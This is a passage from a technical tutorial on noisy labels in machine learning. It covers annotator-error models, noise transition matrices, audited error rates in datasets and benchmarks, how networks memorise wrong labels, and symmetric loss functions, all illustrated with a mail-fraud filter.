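2. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts, and use them to compute how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each answer for each class.
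3. For each message and class, multiply the class's frequency by the probabilities of all the answers the annotators gave. Rescale the results so that they sum to one over the classes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose 20 percent of messages are fraud. Annotators A and B each catch 60 percent of frauds and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless messages, while C catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent. A and B call one message harmless, and C calls it fraud. Step 3 gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0304 for fraud and 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0072 for harmless. The probability of fraud is 0.0304 / 0.0376, or 0.81, so C's label outweighs the other two. In the next round of step 2, the message counts as 0.81 of a missed fraud for both A and B.

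Each round raises the likelihood of the recorded answers or leaves it unchanged. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

The model also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the intended class is fixed. Well-written frauds and bad instructions break this assumption because they can mislead every annotator at once. The model then treats the shared mistake as the correct label and lowers its estimate of the accuracy of anyone who was right. Auditors who use language models as annotators face the same problem. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, compared BIRD's recorded queries with those written by four language models. If each language model is right 65 percent of the time and they err independently, the chance that all four are wrong in the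 same way is at most 0.35^4, or 1.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues chose models from different companies to reduce shared errors, but they offer the 1.5 percent only as an illustration.

### Why two labels per item are not enough

Noise rates are identifiable if only one set of rates would fit an unlimited amount of data. Two labels per message aren't enough, even when the annotators are independent and equally good, because two mail archives with different noise rates can produce the same pairs of labels in the same proportions.

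| | Archive 1 | Archive 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds | 50% | 20% |
| Frauds that an annotator flags | 65% | 95% |
| Harmless messages that an annotator flags | 5% | 20% |
| Both of two annotators flag the message | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Exactly one of two flags it | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| All three of three annotators flag it | 13.7% | 17.8% |

With two annotators, the archives look identical because the data supply only two independent numbers for three unknowns. A third annotator's labels make it possible to tell the archives apart. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) proved in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that three independent labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify instance-dependent noise. The operator still has to pool messages she considers similar to estimate any probability, because three labels on a single message don't reveal its matrix.

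*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) takes the extra labels from each example's two nearest neighbours. This works if close neighbours share an intended label, which is doubtful for a fraudulent letter that closely imitates a bank's real ones.

### Estimating noise from a trained model

Most data sets have one label per item. The chance of recording class j for a message is then

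recorded probability of j = sum over i of q_i × T_ij

where q_i is the probability that the intended class is i. Suppose annotators recorded 62 percent of a group of identical messages as fraud, 34 percent as ordinary and 4 percent as advertising. The messages could all be frauds with careless labels, or they could be a real mixture with perfect labels. More messages of the same kind would not settle it. As *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out, nobody can estimate both T and q from noisy data without a further assumption.

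Developers usually assume that each class has an anchor point, an example that certainly belongs to it. For a fraud anchor, q is (0, 0, 1), and the recorded probabilities are the fraud row of T. A developer therefore trains a model on the recorded labels, finds the message with the highest predicted probability of fraud, and copies the model's three predicted probabilities for that message into the fraud row.

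This makes an entire row depend on the prediction for one message. If an overconfident network gives that message a fraud probability of 0.97, the developer will conclude that annotators miss only 3 percent of frauds. De Juan and colleagues replace the single message with a group. They use one part of the data to train a model to pick out messages likely to carry the label "fraud". They then apply the model to the other part and estimate the row from the recorded labels of the messages it selects. If the model selects 1,000 messages, their guarantee for three classes limits the chance error in each entry to 9 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The bound also includes a term for selected messages that are not frauds, and this term grows when two classes are easy to confuse.

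Confident learning, the method Northcutt and colleagues used, also counts labels over many examples. It requires predictions from a model that was not trained on the labels being checked, because a model trained on them could have fitted their errors. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class on examples recorded as that class. If the threshold for fraud is 0.7 and a message recorded as ordinary has a fraud probability of 0.85, it counts as a fraud recorded as ordinary. The counts fill a table like the one from the expert audit, with the model in place of the experts, and the share outside the diagonal estimates the error rate.

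The method assumes class-conditional noise and a reasonably good model. To check it, Northcutt and colleagues showed flagged examples from ten test sets to crowd workers, five per example. The workers confirmed only 51 percent of the flags on average, with a high of 90 percent for a collection of sound clips and just 20 percent for CIFAR-10. Experts rejected 41 percent of flagged ImageNet labels but also 16 percent of unflagged ones, so the model missed many errors. The flags are therefore useful for deciding which labels to review first, but they are a poor substitute for a random audit.

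### Measured error rates

Published error rates depend heavily on the method. For CIFAR-10N, released in 2022, Jiaheng Wei and colleagues had three crowd workers label each training picture in CIFAR-10 and compared their labels with the original ones. Recent audits mostly cover benchmarks for language models, which use reference answers or software tests instead of labels.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records the corrections to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) examine two benchmarks in which a model has to change a program so that hidden tests pass.

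| Labels or problems checked | Method | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set, 2021 | Model flags, then five crowd workers | 0.5% |
| ImageNet validation set, 2021 | Model flags, then five crowd workers | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per picture, 2022 | Comparison with original labels | about 17% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers, 2022 | Comparison with original labels | about 9% |
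| BIRD, 200 random questions, 2026 | Manual audit | 34% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 questions, 2026 | AI reviewer and SQL experts | 52.8% |
| FrontierMath, 350 problems, June 2026 | AI-assisted and human review | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 138 often-failed problems, February 2026 | At least six engineers per problem | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 problems, July 2026 | Automated filter, then AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% |
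| SWE-bench Pro, 731 problems, July 2026 | Automated filter, then five engineers | 34.1% |

ImageNet's estimated error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. After the expert review, Northcutt and colleagues put the rate closer to 20 percent. But many of the rejected pictures show two objects that each have their own class, so the recorded label is incomplete rather than plainly wrong. The study's figures imply a rate of about 5 percent if we count only pictures for which the experts preferred one different label.

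Estimates for BIRD vary even more. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier audits of the same development set that found errors in 7 percent and 50 percent of questions. They also report that 47 of the 68 errors in their random sample remained after BIRD's team completed an expert review in November 2025.

The 59.4 percent for SWE-bench Verified comes from an OpenAI audit of only the problems that one of its models often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the full set of 500 would be 16 percent. For SWE-bench Pro, reviewers examined only the 286 of 731 problems that an automated filter selected, so the count leaves out any faulty problem that the filter missed. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

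An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. By 12 June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

### How wrong test labels reverse a ranking

Uniform noise shrinks the differences between models but does not reorder them on average. With K classes, a model with true accuracy a agrees with a share

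a × (1 − ε) + (1 − a) × ε / (K − 1)

of the recorded labels. For three classes and ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 + 0.85 × a, so a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.7. Chance can still reverse so small a lead on a short test.

Systematic label errors can reverse one model's large lead over another if one of the models has learned to repeat them. This could happen if 80 of 1,000 test labels were wrong, and most of those were frauds recorded as ordinary.

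| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 920 correctly labelled messages | 874 | 865 |
| Gives the intended answer on the other 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Gives the recorded answer on the other 80 | 10 | 55 |
| Measured accuracy | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| True accuracy | 93.4% | 88.5% |

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full set. But on the pictures whose labels they had corrected, the model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th, and the model that ranked last rose to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that matches a wrong label cannot also match its correction. The reversal still shows that the higher-ranked models repeated more of the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels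 if pictures with corrected labels made up 9 percent of the test set instead of 2.9 percent.

BIRD has enough label errors to change how systems rank. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems. Some moved by as many as nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62 to 81 percent. The sample is small, but before correction it ranked the systems much as the full set did (a correlation of 0.85). After correction, the correlation with the full set's ranking fell to 0.32. Zhou and colleagues estimate that BIRD cannot reliably separate two systems whose scores differ by less than about 5 points.

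FrontierMath had a similar share of errors, yet Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The rankings probably held because models rarely arrive at the same wrong number as a faulty answer key, so they all lose the point. In SWE-bench Verified, however, some models could match the faulty key. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems its auditors considered almost impossible. One test required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

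An operator who only wants to know which of two filters is better can skip most of the relabelling. When both filters give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so relabelling that message doesn't affect the comparison. If they disagree on 120 of 1,000 test messages, experts need to relabel only those 120 to find the true difference in accuracy on that test.

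## What wrong labels do to a model trained with cross-entropy

An operator who knows how many labels are wrong in each class can predict much of what a model will learn from them. A flexible model's answers depend only on the pattern of the errors when data is unlimited, but the model can also memorise individual labels when the training set is finite.

### What cross-entropy learns from unlimited data

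If the intended classes of a group of identical messages have probabilities q, and T is the transition matrix, annotators record class j with probability r_j, the sum over i of q_i × T_ij. Training compares the model's probabilities p only with the recorded labels, and cross-entropy is a proper loss, so its average is lowest when p equals r. Given enough data, a flexible network therefore learns the probabilities of the recorded labels.

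Suppose a message is certainly ordinary and annotators make uniform errors at a rate of 0.4. Then q is (1, 0, 0) and r is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The model still correctly predicts "ordinary", but with a confidence of 0.6 when it should be 1.

For K classes and any q, uniform noise at rate ε gives

r_j = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − ε × K/(K − 1)) × q_j

The noise keeps the class probabilities in the same order as long as the factor in front of q_j is positive, which means ε < (K − 1)/K. The limit is 1/2 for two classes, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten. At the limit, all classes are equally likely to be recorded, whatever the message, so the labels contain no information.

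When the noise rate ε is below the limit, noise still makes the best class harder to identify. With three classes and ε = 0.4, true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (0.4, 0.32, 0.28). The lead of "ordinary" over "advertising" falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and a developer needs about six times as many messages to detect it as reliably.

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that if a network's probabilities converge to the true ones as the amount of training data grows, training on uniformly noisy labels still leads to the lowest possible error rate for any ε below (K − 1)/K. They concluded that such networks need no protection against uniform noise.

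That conclusion covers only operators who use the most probable class. With two classes and uniform noise of 0.1, even a message that is certain to be harmless gets a fraud probability of 0.1. An operator who flags every message with a fraud probability above 0.01 would therefore flag everything. To correct for the noise, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108.

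### Uneven noise changes the decision

Suppose annotators record 40 percent of frauds as harmless and never make the opposite mistake. The recorded probability of fraud is then 0.6 times the true one. A message with a true probability of 0.7 gets 0.42, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 delivers it. More generally, if annotators flag a share a of harmless messages and miss a share b of frauds, the threshold t should become

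a + (1 − a − b) × t

The correct threshold here is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5, the filter makes the wrong decision on every message with a true fraud probability between 0.5 and 0.83.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the model has already learned r correctly. The model also passes a calibration check against the recorded labels, since 42 percent of the messages it scores at 0.42 are labeled "fraud".

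The same thing happens with the audited matrix for three classes, in which annotators record 34 percent of frauds as ordinary. If a message has a 70 percent chance of being fraud and a 30 percent chance of being ordinary, annotators record it as fraud with probability 0.44 and as ordinary with probability 0.53, so the filter classifies it as ordinary. Annotators record well-written frauds as ordinary 66 percent of the time, so the filter classifies such a message as ordinary even when it is certainly fraud.

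### Networks can fit random labels

In a finite training set, each message usually has one label. A network that can tell all the messages apart can give each recorded label a probability near 1, which brings the training loss close to zero no matter how many labels are wrong.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. The table gives results without data augmentation or other explicit measures against overfitting.

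| Network | Test accuracy, original labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks reproduced labels that had no connection to the pictures, and their test accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the original labels. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on over a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

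They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n different examples with d features. For 1,000 messages with 50 features, 2,050 parameters are enough. The network can first project the messages onto a line so that each lands at a different point, which takes d parameters. Each message then gets one hidden unit, which switches on just before that message's point. If the units' output weights are set from left to right, each one can produce its own message's label without changing the outputs for earlier messages.

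These results rule out the simplest explanation of why networks do well on new data, which is that they can only represent simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats why they do well as a puzzle. The results also don't show that a network memorises when there is a real pattern to learn.

### Why the shared pattern usually comes first

The slope of cross-entropy helps explain the order in which a model learns. For example, a linear classifier for two classes might be trained on 1,000 messages, 100 of which have the wrong label. One shared feature is +1 for every message that should be labeled fraud and −1 for every message that should be labeled harmless. Each message also has a private feature, such as an odd phrase, that appears in no other message. Each message changes the weights on its features in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the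 model gives to that message's label, right or wrong.

| Probability of the intended label | Pull on shared weight, correct labels | Opposite pull, wrong labels | Pull on private weight, correct label | Pull on private weight, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 450 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At the start, the net pull on the shared weight is 400, which is 800 times the pull on any private weight. The classifier therefore learns the shared pattern quickly and gives the intended answer even for the wrongly labelled messages. As it becomes more confident, the correct labels pull less and the wrong ones pull more. The pulls on the shared weight cancel when the classifier gives the intended answer a probability of 0.9, which is what it would learn from unlimited data. A message with a wrong label then pulls on its private weight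 nine times as hard as one with a correct label, and the classifier slowly memorises the wrong labels.

In this example, memorisation does not reduce accuracy on new messages, because they have none of the private features, but it does harm calibration. Once the private weights account for the wrong labels, the shared weight can grow again, and the confidence on new messages rises from 0.9 towards 1. In a real network, the features that identify one message also occur in others, so memorising a fraud labelled "ordinary" can make the network classify similar frauds as ordinary.

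*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that a linear classifier goes through both stages on a less artificial data set. The data form two compact clusters, with slightly fewer features than examples. Gradient descent on cross-entropy first makes the classifier better at predicting the true classes of wrongly labelled examples, but the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label. The paper reports the same stages in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of the labels randomised. For many of the wrongly labelled pictures, the network predicted the true class early in training and the wrong label later.

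*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a random label can repeat the true class, so randomising a share p of the labels in a dataset with K classes changes only p − p/K of them on average. With ten classes, randomising 40 percent of the labels makes an average of 36 percent wrong.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues had earlier shown the pattern experimentally in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 to 80 percent of the labels randomised. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then declined as the networks fitted the noise. In a separate test, they trained a network from 100 different random starts, each time for one epoch (a single pass through the data). On real data, many examples were consistently classified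 correctly or consistently misclassified across runs. On random data, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly, which suggests that the early successes on real data came from patterns that many examples share.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) gives more exact timings for simple fully connected networks, averaged over ten runs. At epoch 5, the networks predicted the intended label for 96 percent of the wrongly labelled examples when the noise rate was 20 percent, and for 83 percent when it was 80 percent. By then they had memorised at most 3 percent of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, reached its halfway point between epochs 18 and 23, and covered 96 to 98 percent of the wrong labels by epoch 200.

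Language models can behave in the same way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic reasoning tasks that included sums with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer (5485 in this example) to nearly all the wrongly labelled sums. They later memorised the wrong answers but remained almost perfect on new problems, much like the classifier with private features.

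Networks do not always fit the correct labels first, however. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studied modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and computed every gradient from the full training set. The networks began to fit the wrong labels before the correct ones, especially when the noise rate was low. The paper's explanation is that the full-batch gradient gives each wrongly labelled example a stronger individual push and repeats it at every step. With small batches, the push varies from one batch to the next, and the early fitting of wrong labels weakens or disappears. The task probably matters too. If a rule is hard to find, the correctly labelled examples do not pull the network strongly in a shared direction at the start, so a developer should not assume that early answers are trustworthy on a task the network learns slowly.

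Wrong labels also have to stay the same for a network to memorise them. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that makes new random label flips throughout training. At first, the network learns the real signal and the peculiarities of individual examples. The changing labels then stop the memorisation from growing, while the network keeps learning the signal. Annotators' mistakes don't limit memorisation in this way, because they stay the same from one epoch to the next.

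### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Some experiments suggest that networks can classify well even when most of their training labels are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correctly labelled examples and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a four-layer convolutional network classified 91 percent of MNIST digits correctly. With ten random labels for each correct one, a 101-layer network reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

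These results look inconsistent with the figures that Liu and colleagues report for networks trained with cross-entropy to the end of a normal schedule.

| Share of labels randomised | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 48.2% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 37.4% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 18.1% |

Much of the difference comes from the number of correct labels. Randomising 80 percent of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels leaves about 10,000 untouched. Rolnick and colleagues kept all 50,000 and added half a million random ones, so their data had a higher noise rate but five times as many reliable labels.

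In one experiment on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. A simple calculation predicts nearly the same increase. With α random labels per correct one, the right class's share of the labels exceeds each wrong class's share by 1/(1 + α). Detecting a difference of that size takes a total number of labels proportional to (1 + α)², of which a fraction 1/(1 + α) are correct. The number of correct labels needed should therefore grow in proportion to 1 + α, which is a factor of 4.6 between the two cases, compared with 5 in the experiment.

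The design also made memorisation difficult, because the random labels were attached to copies of the same pictures. One picture could appear eleven times with conflicting labels, and no network can reproduce them all. This may explain part of the robustness, although the results hardly changed when Rolnick and colleagues used new pictures instead of copies in a smaller test on MNIST.

The type of noise matters as well. One experiment on MNIST used twenty noisy labels for each correct one and made some wrong classes more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as likely as the right one. The theory for unlimited data predicts this, because the most probable recorded class is still the intended one. The experiment therefore gives an operator no reason to expect good accuracy on well-written frauds if annotators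 record most of them as ordinary.

The results also differ partly because of when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues measured test error after the networks had fitted every label, while Arpit and colleagues found higher accuracy earlier in training. In some settings, even a model that fits every label can do well, which is called benign overfitting. Theorists have shown that, for certain linear classifiers, the error against noisy test labels can approach the noise rate, which means almost no errors against the intended labels. According to *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025), earlier proofs covered rather specialised data, and the strong-signal case was the least well understood.

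A developer with plenty of correct labels and roughly uniform errors may need no special method, particularly if she stops training early. She should check the error pattern before skipping one, because uneven errors can produce a wrong answer no matter how much data she has.

### When random flips defeat a linear classifier

The reassuring theory about uniform noise assumes that the model can represent the recorded probabilities. Without that assumption, even rare random flips can ruin a classifier. The best-known proof concerns boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss.

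*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) considers every convex loss that decreases smoothly towards zero as the margin grows and has a negative slope at zero. These include the logistic loss, which is two-class cross-entropy (*The perils of being unhinged*, 2021). For any such loss and any rate of random label flips between zero and one half, there is a data set of four examples that a linear classifier can classify perfectly without noise. When labels are flipped at that rate, the linear classifier that minimises the loss gets two of the four wrong.

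Each example in the construction has two features, and its correct label is positive. The next table uses logistic loss, a flip rate of 0.1 and a value of 0.01 for the construction's small constant. With these settings, the weights that minimise the average loss are about 2.3 and 18.8.

| Features | Copies | Learned probability of "positive" | Recorded probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
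| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.9 |

The model classifies the two copies at (0.01, −0.01) as negative. Raising the first weight to 220 would give them a probability of 0.9, but it would also give the example at (1, 0) a score of 220, and that example's flipped labels would add about 22 to its average loss. A large negative second weight would misclassify the example at (0.01, 0.05). Minimising the loss therefore means misclassifying the pair, much as it meant misclassifying nine of the ten points in the earlier counterexample. Long and Servedio proved that neither stopping early nor limiting the size of the weights prevents such failures in general.

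Some convex losses handle wrong labels worse than others. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) notes that the penalty on a badly misclassified example grows exponentially in AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, but only about linearly in LogitBoost, which uses logistic loss. At a margin of −10, the penalty is about 22,000 in AdaBoost and 10 in LogitBoost. LogitBoost is therefore much more robust in practice, but the theorem still applies to it.

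Many researchers took the theorem to show that convex losses were at fault. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) said more cautiously that the weakness might lie in the loss, the algorithm or their combination. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argued that the cause in this case is a third component, the linear model. They first extended the negative result to proper losses that treat the two classes differently. They then wrote a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of model with the same losses. On Long and Servedio's data, its linear classifiers fell to 50 percent accuracy, while its decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers learned the correct probability of 1 minus the flip rate. A decision tree needs no splits to do this, because 90 percent of the recorded labels in the example above are positive.

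Adding a constant term to the linear classifier would fix its failure on these four examples. But the failure returns if the data also contain the mirror image of each example with the opposite label, because symmetry then keeps the best constant at zero. On this larger dataset, a tree needs only one split, on the sign of the first feature.

The reply is convincing about this data set. Long and Servedio's own explanation supports it, because they say the failure relies on forcing a linear classifier to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. They also mention boosting methods with more flexible models that tolerate random flips. In the conference version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure to linear separators rather than to the losses or the algorithms. That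 goes a little far as general guidance, since a developer who has to keep a linear model can still change the loss.

Replacing the linear model with a tree can also lead to overfitting. Mansour and colleagues rule this out by assuming that training covers the whole population, but on an ordinary mail archive with one label per message, a sufficiently deep tree can memorise every wrong label. The warning about linear models also applies when developers keep a large network fixed and train only a linear layer on its outputs.

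### Signs in the training curves

A developer can often see memorisation while training is still running.

| What the curves show | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy pauses near the share of correct labels, then climbs | The network has learned the shared patterns and is starting to memorise | Whether the pause agrees with the audited error rate |
| Validation accuracy falls while training accuracy rises | Memorisation or another form of overfitting | The saved model from the peak |
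| Training accuracy ends above the share of correct labels | The network has memorised some wrong labels | Its answers on messages that experts relabelled |
| A group of training examples keeps a high loss while the rest falls | Wrong labels or difficult examples | The messages themselves |
| The curves look normal, but the model rarely predicts one class | Annotators may often miss that class | Expert labels for a random sample |

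The pause is clearest when noise is high. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, training accuracy at epoch 5 was still close to 1 minus the noise rate. Final training accuracy is a firmer test of whether the model has fitted the wrong labels. At the audited error rate of 8 percent, a model with 99 percent training accuracy has reproduced at least seven eighths of them.

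The developer can use the 40 mistakes found in the audit of 500 messages to test for memorisation, provided she leaves their recorded labels in the training set for a trial run. After each epoch, she can count how many of the 40 messages the model gives the intended label and how many it gives the recorded one. If messages switch from the intended label to the recorded one as training continues, that is direct evidence of memorisation.

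A high loss on one example is weaker evidence that its label is wrong. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for noisy data rely on the assumption that examples with a consistently small loss have correct labels. But rare and difficult examples with correct labels can also have a high loss, so deleting every high-loss message could remove the frauds that the filter most needs to learn.

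The validation curve can also be misleading. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* cites a theoretical model in which, with moderate label noise, test error can fall a second time late in training, at least for smaller models. If the validation labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, validation accuracy can keep rising while the filter gets better at repeating those mistakes.

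## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

A few randomly flipped labels can ruin a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, and a large network trained with it eventually memorises the wrong labels. Some losses reduce both problems without requiring an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The best known have a simple algebraic property that makes uniform noise harmless in theory. In practice, much of their benefit comes from giving little weight to training examples whose labels have low probability under the model.

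### The symmetry condition

A loss is symmetric if, for every prediction, the penalties for the K possible labels add up to the same constant C. One example is absolute error, which adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and the one-hot label, ignoring their signs. The recorded class contributes 1 − p_y. The other classes contribute their own probabilities, which also add up to 1 − p_y, so

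absolute error = 2 × (1 − p_y)

Papers usually call this mean absolute error, or MAE. It is twice the expected zero-one loss, and the factor of 2 only changes the step size. MAE is symmetric because the probabilities add up to one, so the penalties over all K labels always add up to 2 × (K − 1). Zero-one loss is also symmetric. Its penalties always add up to K − 1, because a filter's answer matches one label and differs from the rest.

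The table gives the sum of the penalties for the labels "ordinary", "advertising" and "fraud".

| Filter's probabilities | Zero-one loss | Absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 2 | 4 | 3.51 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 4 | 4.83 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 2 | 4 | 9.23 |

Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over all possible labels grows as the filter becomes more confident. Uniform noise spreads wrong labels across all the incorrect classes, so it adds a larger cross-entropy penalty for confident filters than for cautious ones.

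### Why uniform noise leaves the ranking unchanged

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a symmetric loss has the same minimiser with and without uniform noise. Suppose annotators replace each label with probability ε. If L_y is the penalty for the intended label, the average penalty for the recorded label is

(1 − ε) × L_y + ε/(K − 1) × (sum of the penalties for the other labels)

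Symmetry makes the sum in brackets equal to C − L_y. Substituting this and averaging over all messages gives

noisy risk = (1 − ε × K/(K − 1)) × clean risk + ε × C/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every classifier. The factor in front of the clean risk is positive when ε is below (K − 1)/K, so the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. With three classes and ε = 0.4, the factor is 0.4 and the last term is 0.8 for absolute error. Two filters with clean risks of 0.2 and 0.3 then have noisy risks of 0.88 and 0.92, so their order is unchanged.

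The proof makes no assumption about the model. This is an advantage over cross-entropy, for which the favourable results about uniform noise require a model flexible enough to represent the recorded probabilities. On Long and Servedio's four examples with a flip rate of 0.1, the linear classifier that minimises logistic loss gets two examples wrong and has an average absolute error of about 0.78 on the noisy labels. Weights of 1,000 and 0 classify all four examples correctly and have an average absolute error of about 0.20, so the better classifier has the lower absolute error. However, absolute error isn't convex in the weights, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the minimiser.

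### When the noise is uneven

Ghosh and colleagues also considered noise whose rate varies between messages while all wrong classes remain equally likely. Messages with more noise then count for less in the noisy risk, which can change the ranking. A classifier with zero loss on the intended labels still comes first. If the lowest possible clean risk is ρ, the classifier that minimises the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most

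ρ / (1 − ε_max × K/(K − 1))

where ε_max is the highest noise rate for any message. With three classes, a highest rate of 0.4 and ρ = 0.02, the limit is 0.05.

For class-conditional noise, their theorem again needs a classifier with zero loss on the intended labels. It also needs a limit on each penalty, which absolute error meets. Finally, annotators must record each class correctly more often than they record it as any other class. The audited mail archive meets this last condition, since annotators record 62 percent of frauds as fraud and 34 percent as ordinary. But zero loss requires every message to have an obvious class, and the earlier message with a 70 percent chance of being fraud does not. Annotators record that message as ordinary more often than not, so the filter with the lowest absolute error labels it ordinary, as would the filter with the lowest cross-entropy.

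A symmetric loss cannot recover an intended label that is in the minority among the recorded labels. Annotators record 66 percent of well-written frauds as ordinary, for example, so even a filter that could recognise these frauds perfectly would have a lower absolute error if it called them ordinary.

### Losing the probabilities

If annotators record class k with probability r_k for a group of identical messages, the average absolute error of a report p is

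2 × (1 − sum over k of r_k × p_k)

The expected absolute error, like the expected zero-one loss, is lowest when the filter puts all its probability on the class with the largest r_k. A filter that minimised absolute error perfectly would give a fraud probability of zero to a message with a 2 percent chance of being fraud, so the operator who wants to flag everything above 1 percent would deliver that message.

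In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) proved that a loss with this kind of robustness, meaning that its minimisers remain minimisers under noise, is never strictly proper. A strictly proper loss has only one best report, which is q for the intended labels and r for the recorded ones. Noise makes q and r different, so no single report can be best for both. They also proved that symmetric losses do not guarantee calibration.

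Olmin and Lindsten doubt the theory's practical value. Given enough data, a flexible network trained with cross-entropy under uniform noise also picks the same most probable class as it would with clean labels, so the theory gives little reason to expect better accuracy from a symmetric loss. In a small demonstration with two classes, they flipped labels with probability 0.2 and stopped training early. The network reached 98.4 percent accuracy on clean test data, against 99.2 percent for a network trained on clean labels, although the noisy labels made its predictions less certain.

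Their argument is strong for flexible networks. Cross-entropy also gives the developer probabilities she can correct once she knows the noise rates, while she can't correct a report of (1, 0, 0). But the argument doesn't cover a linear filter, which can give the wrong class the highest probability when trained with cross-entropy, even with unlimited data.

### Why wrong labels have less influence

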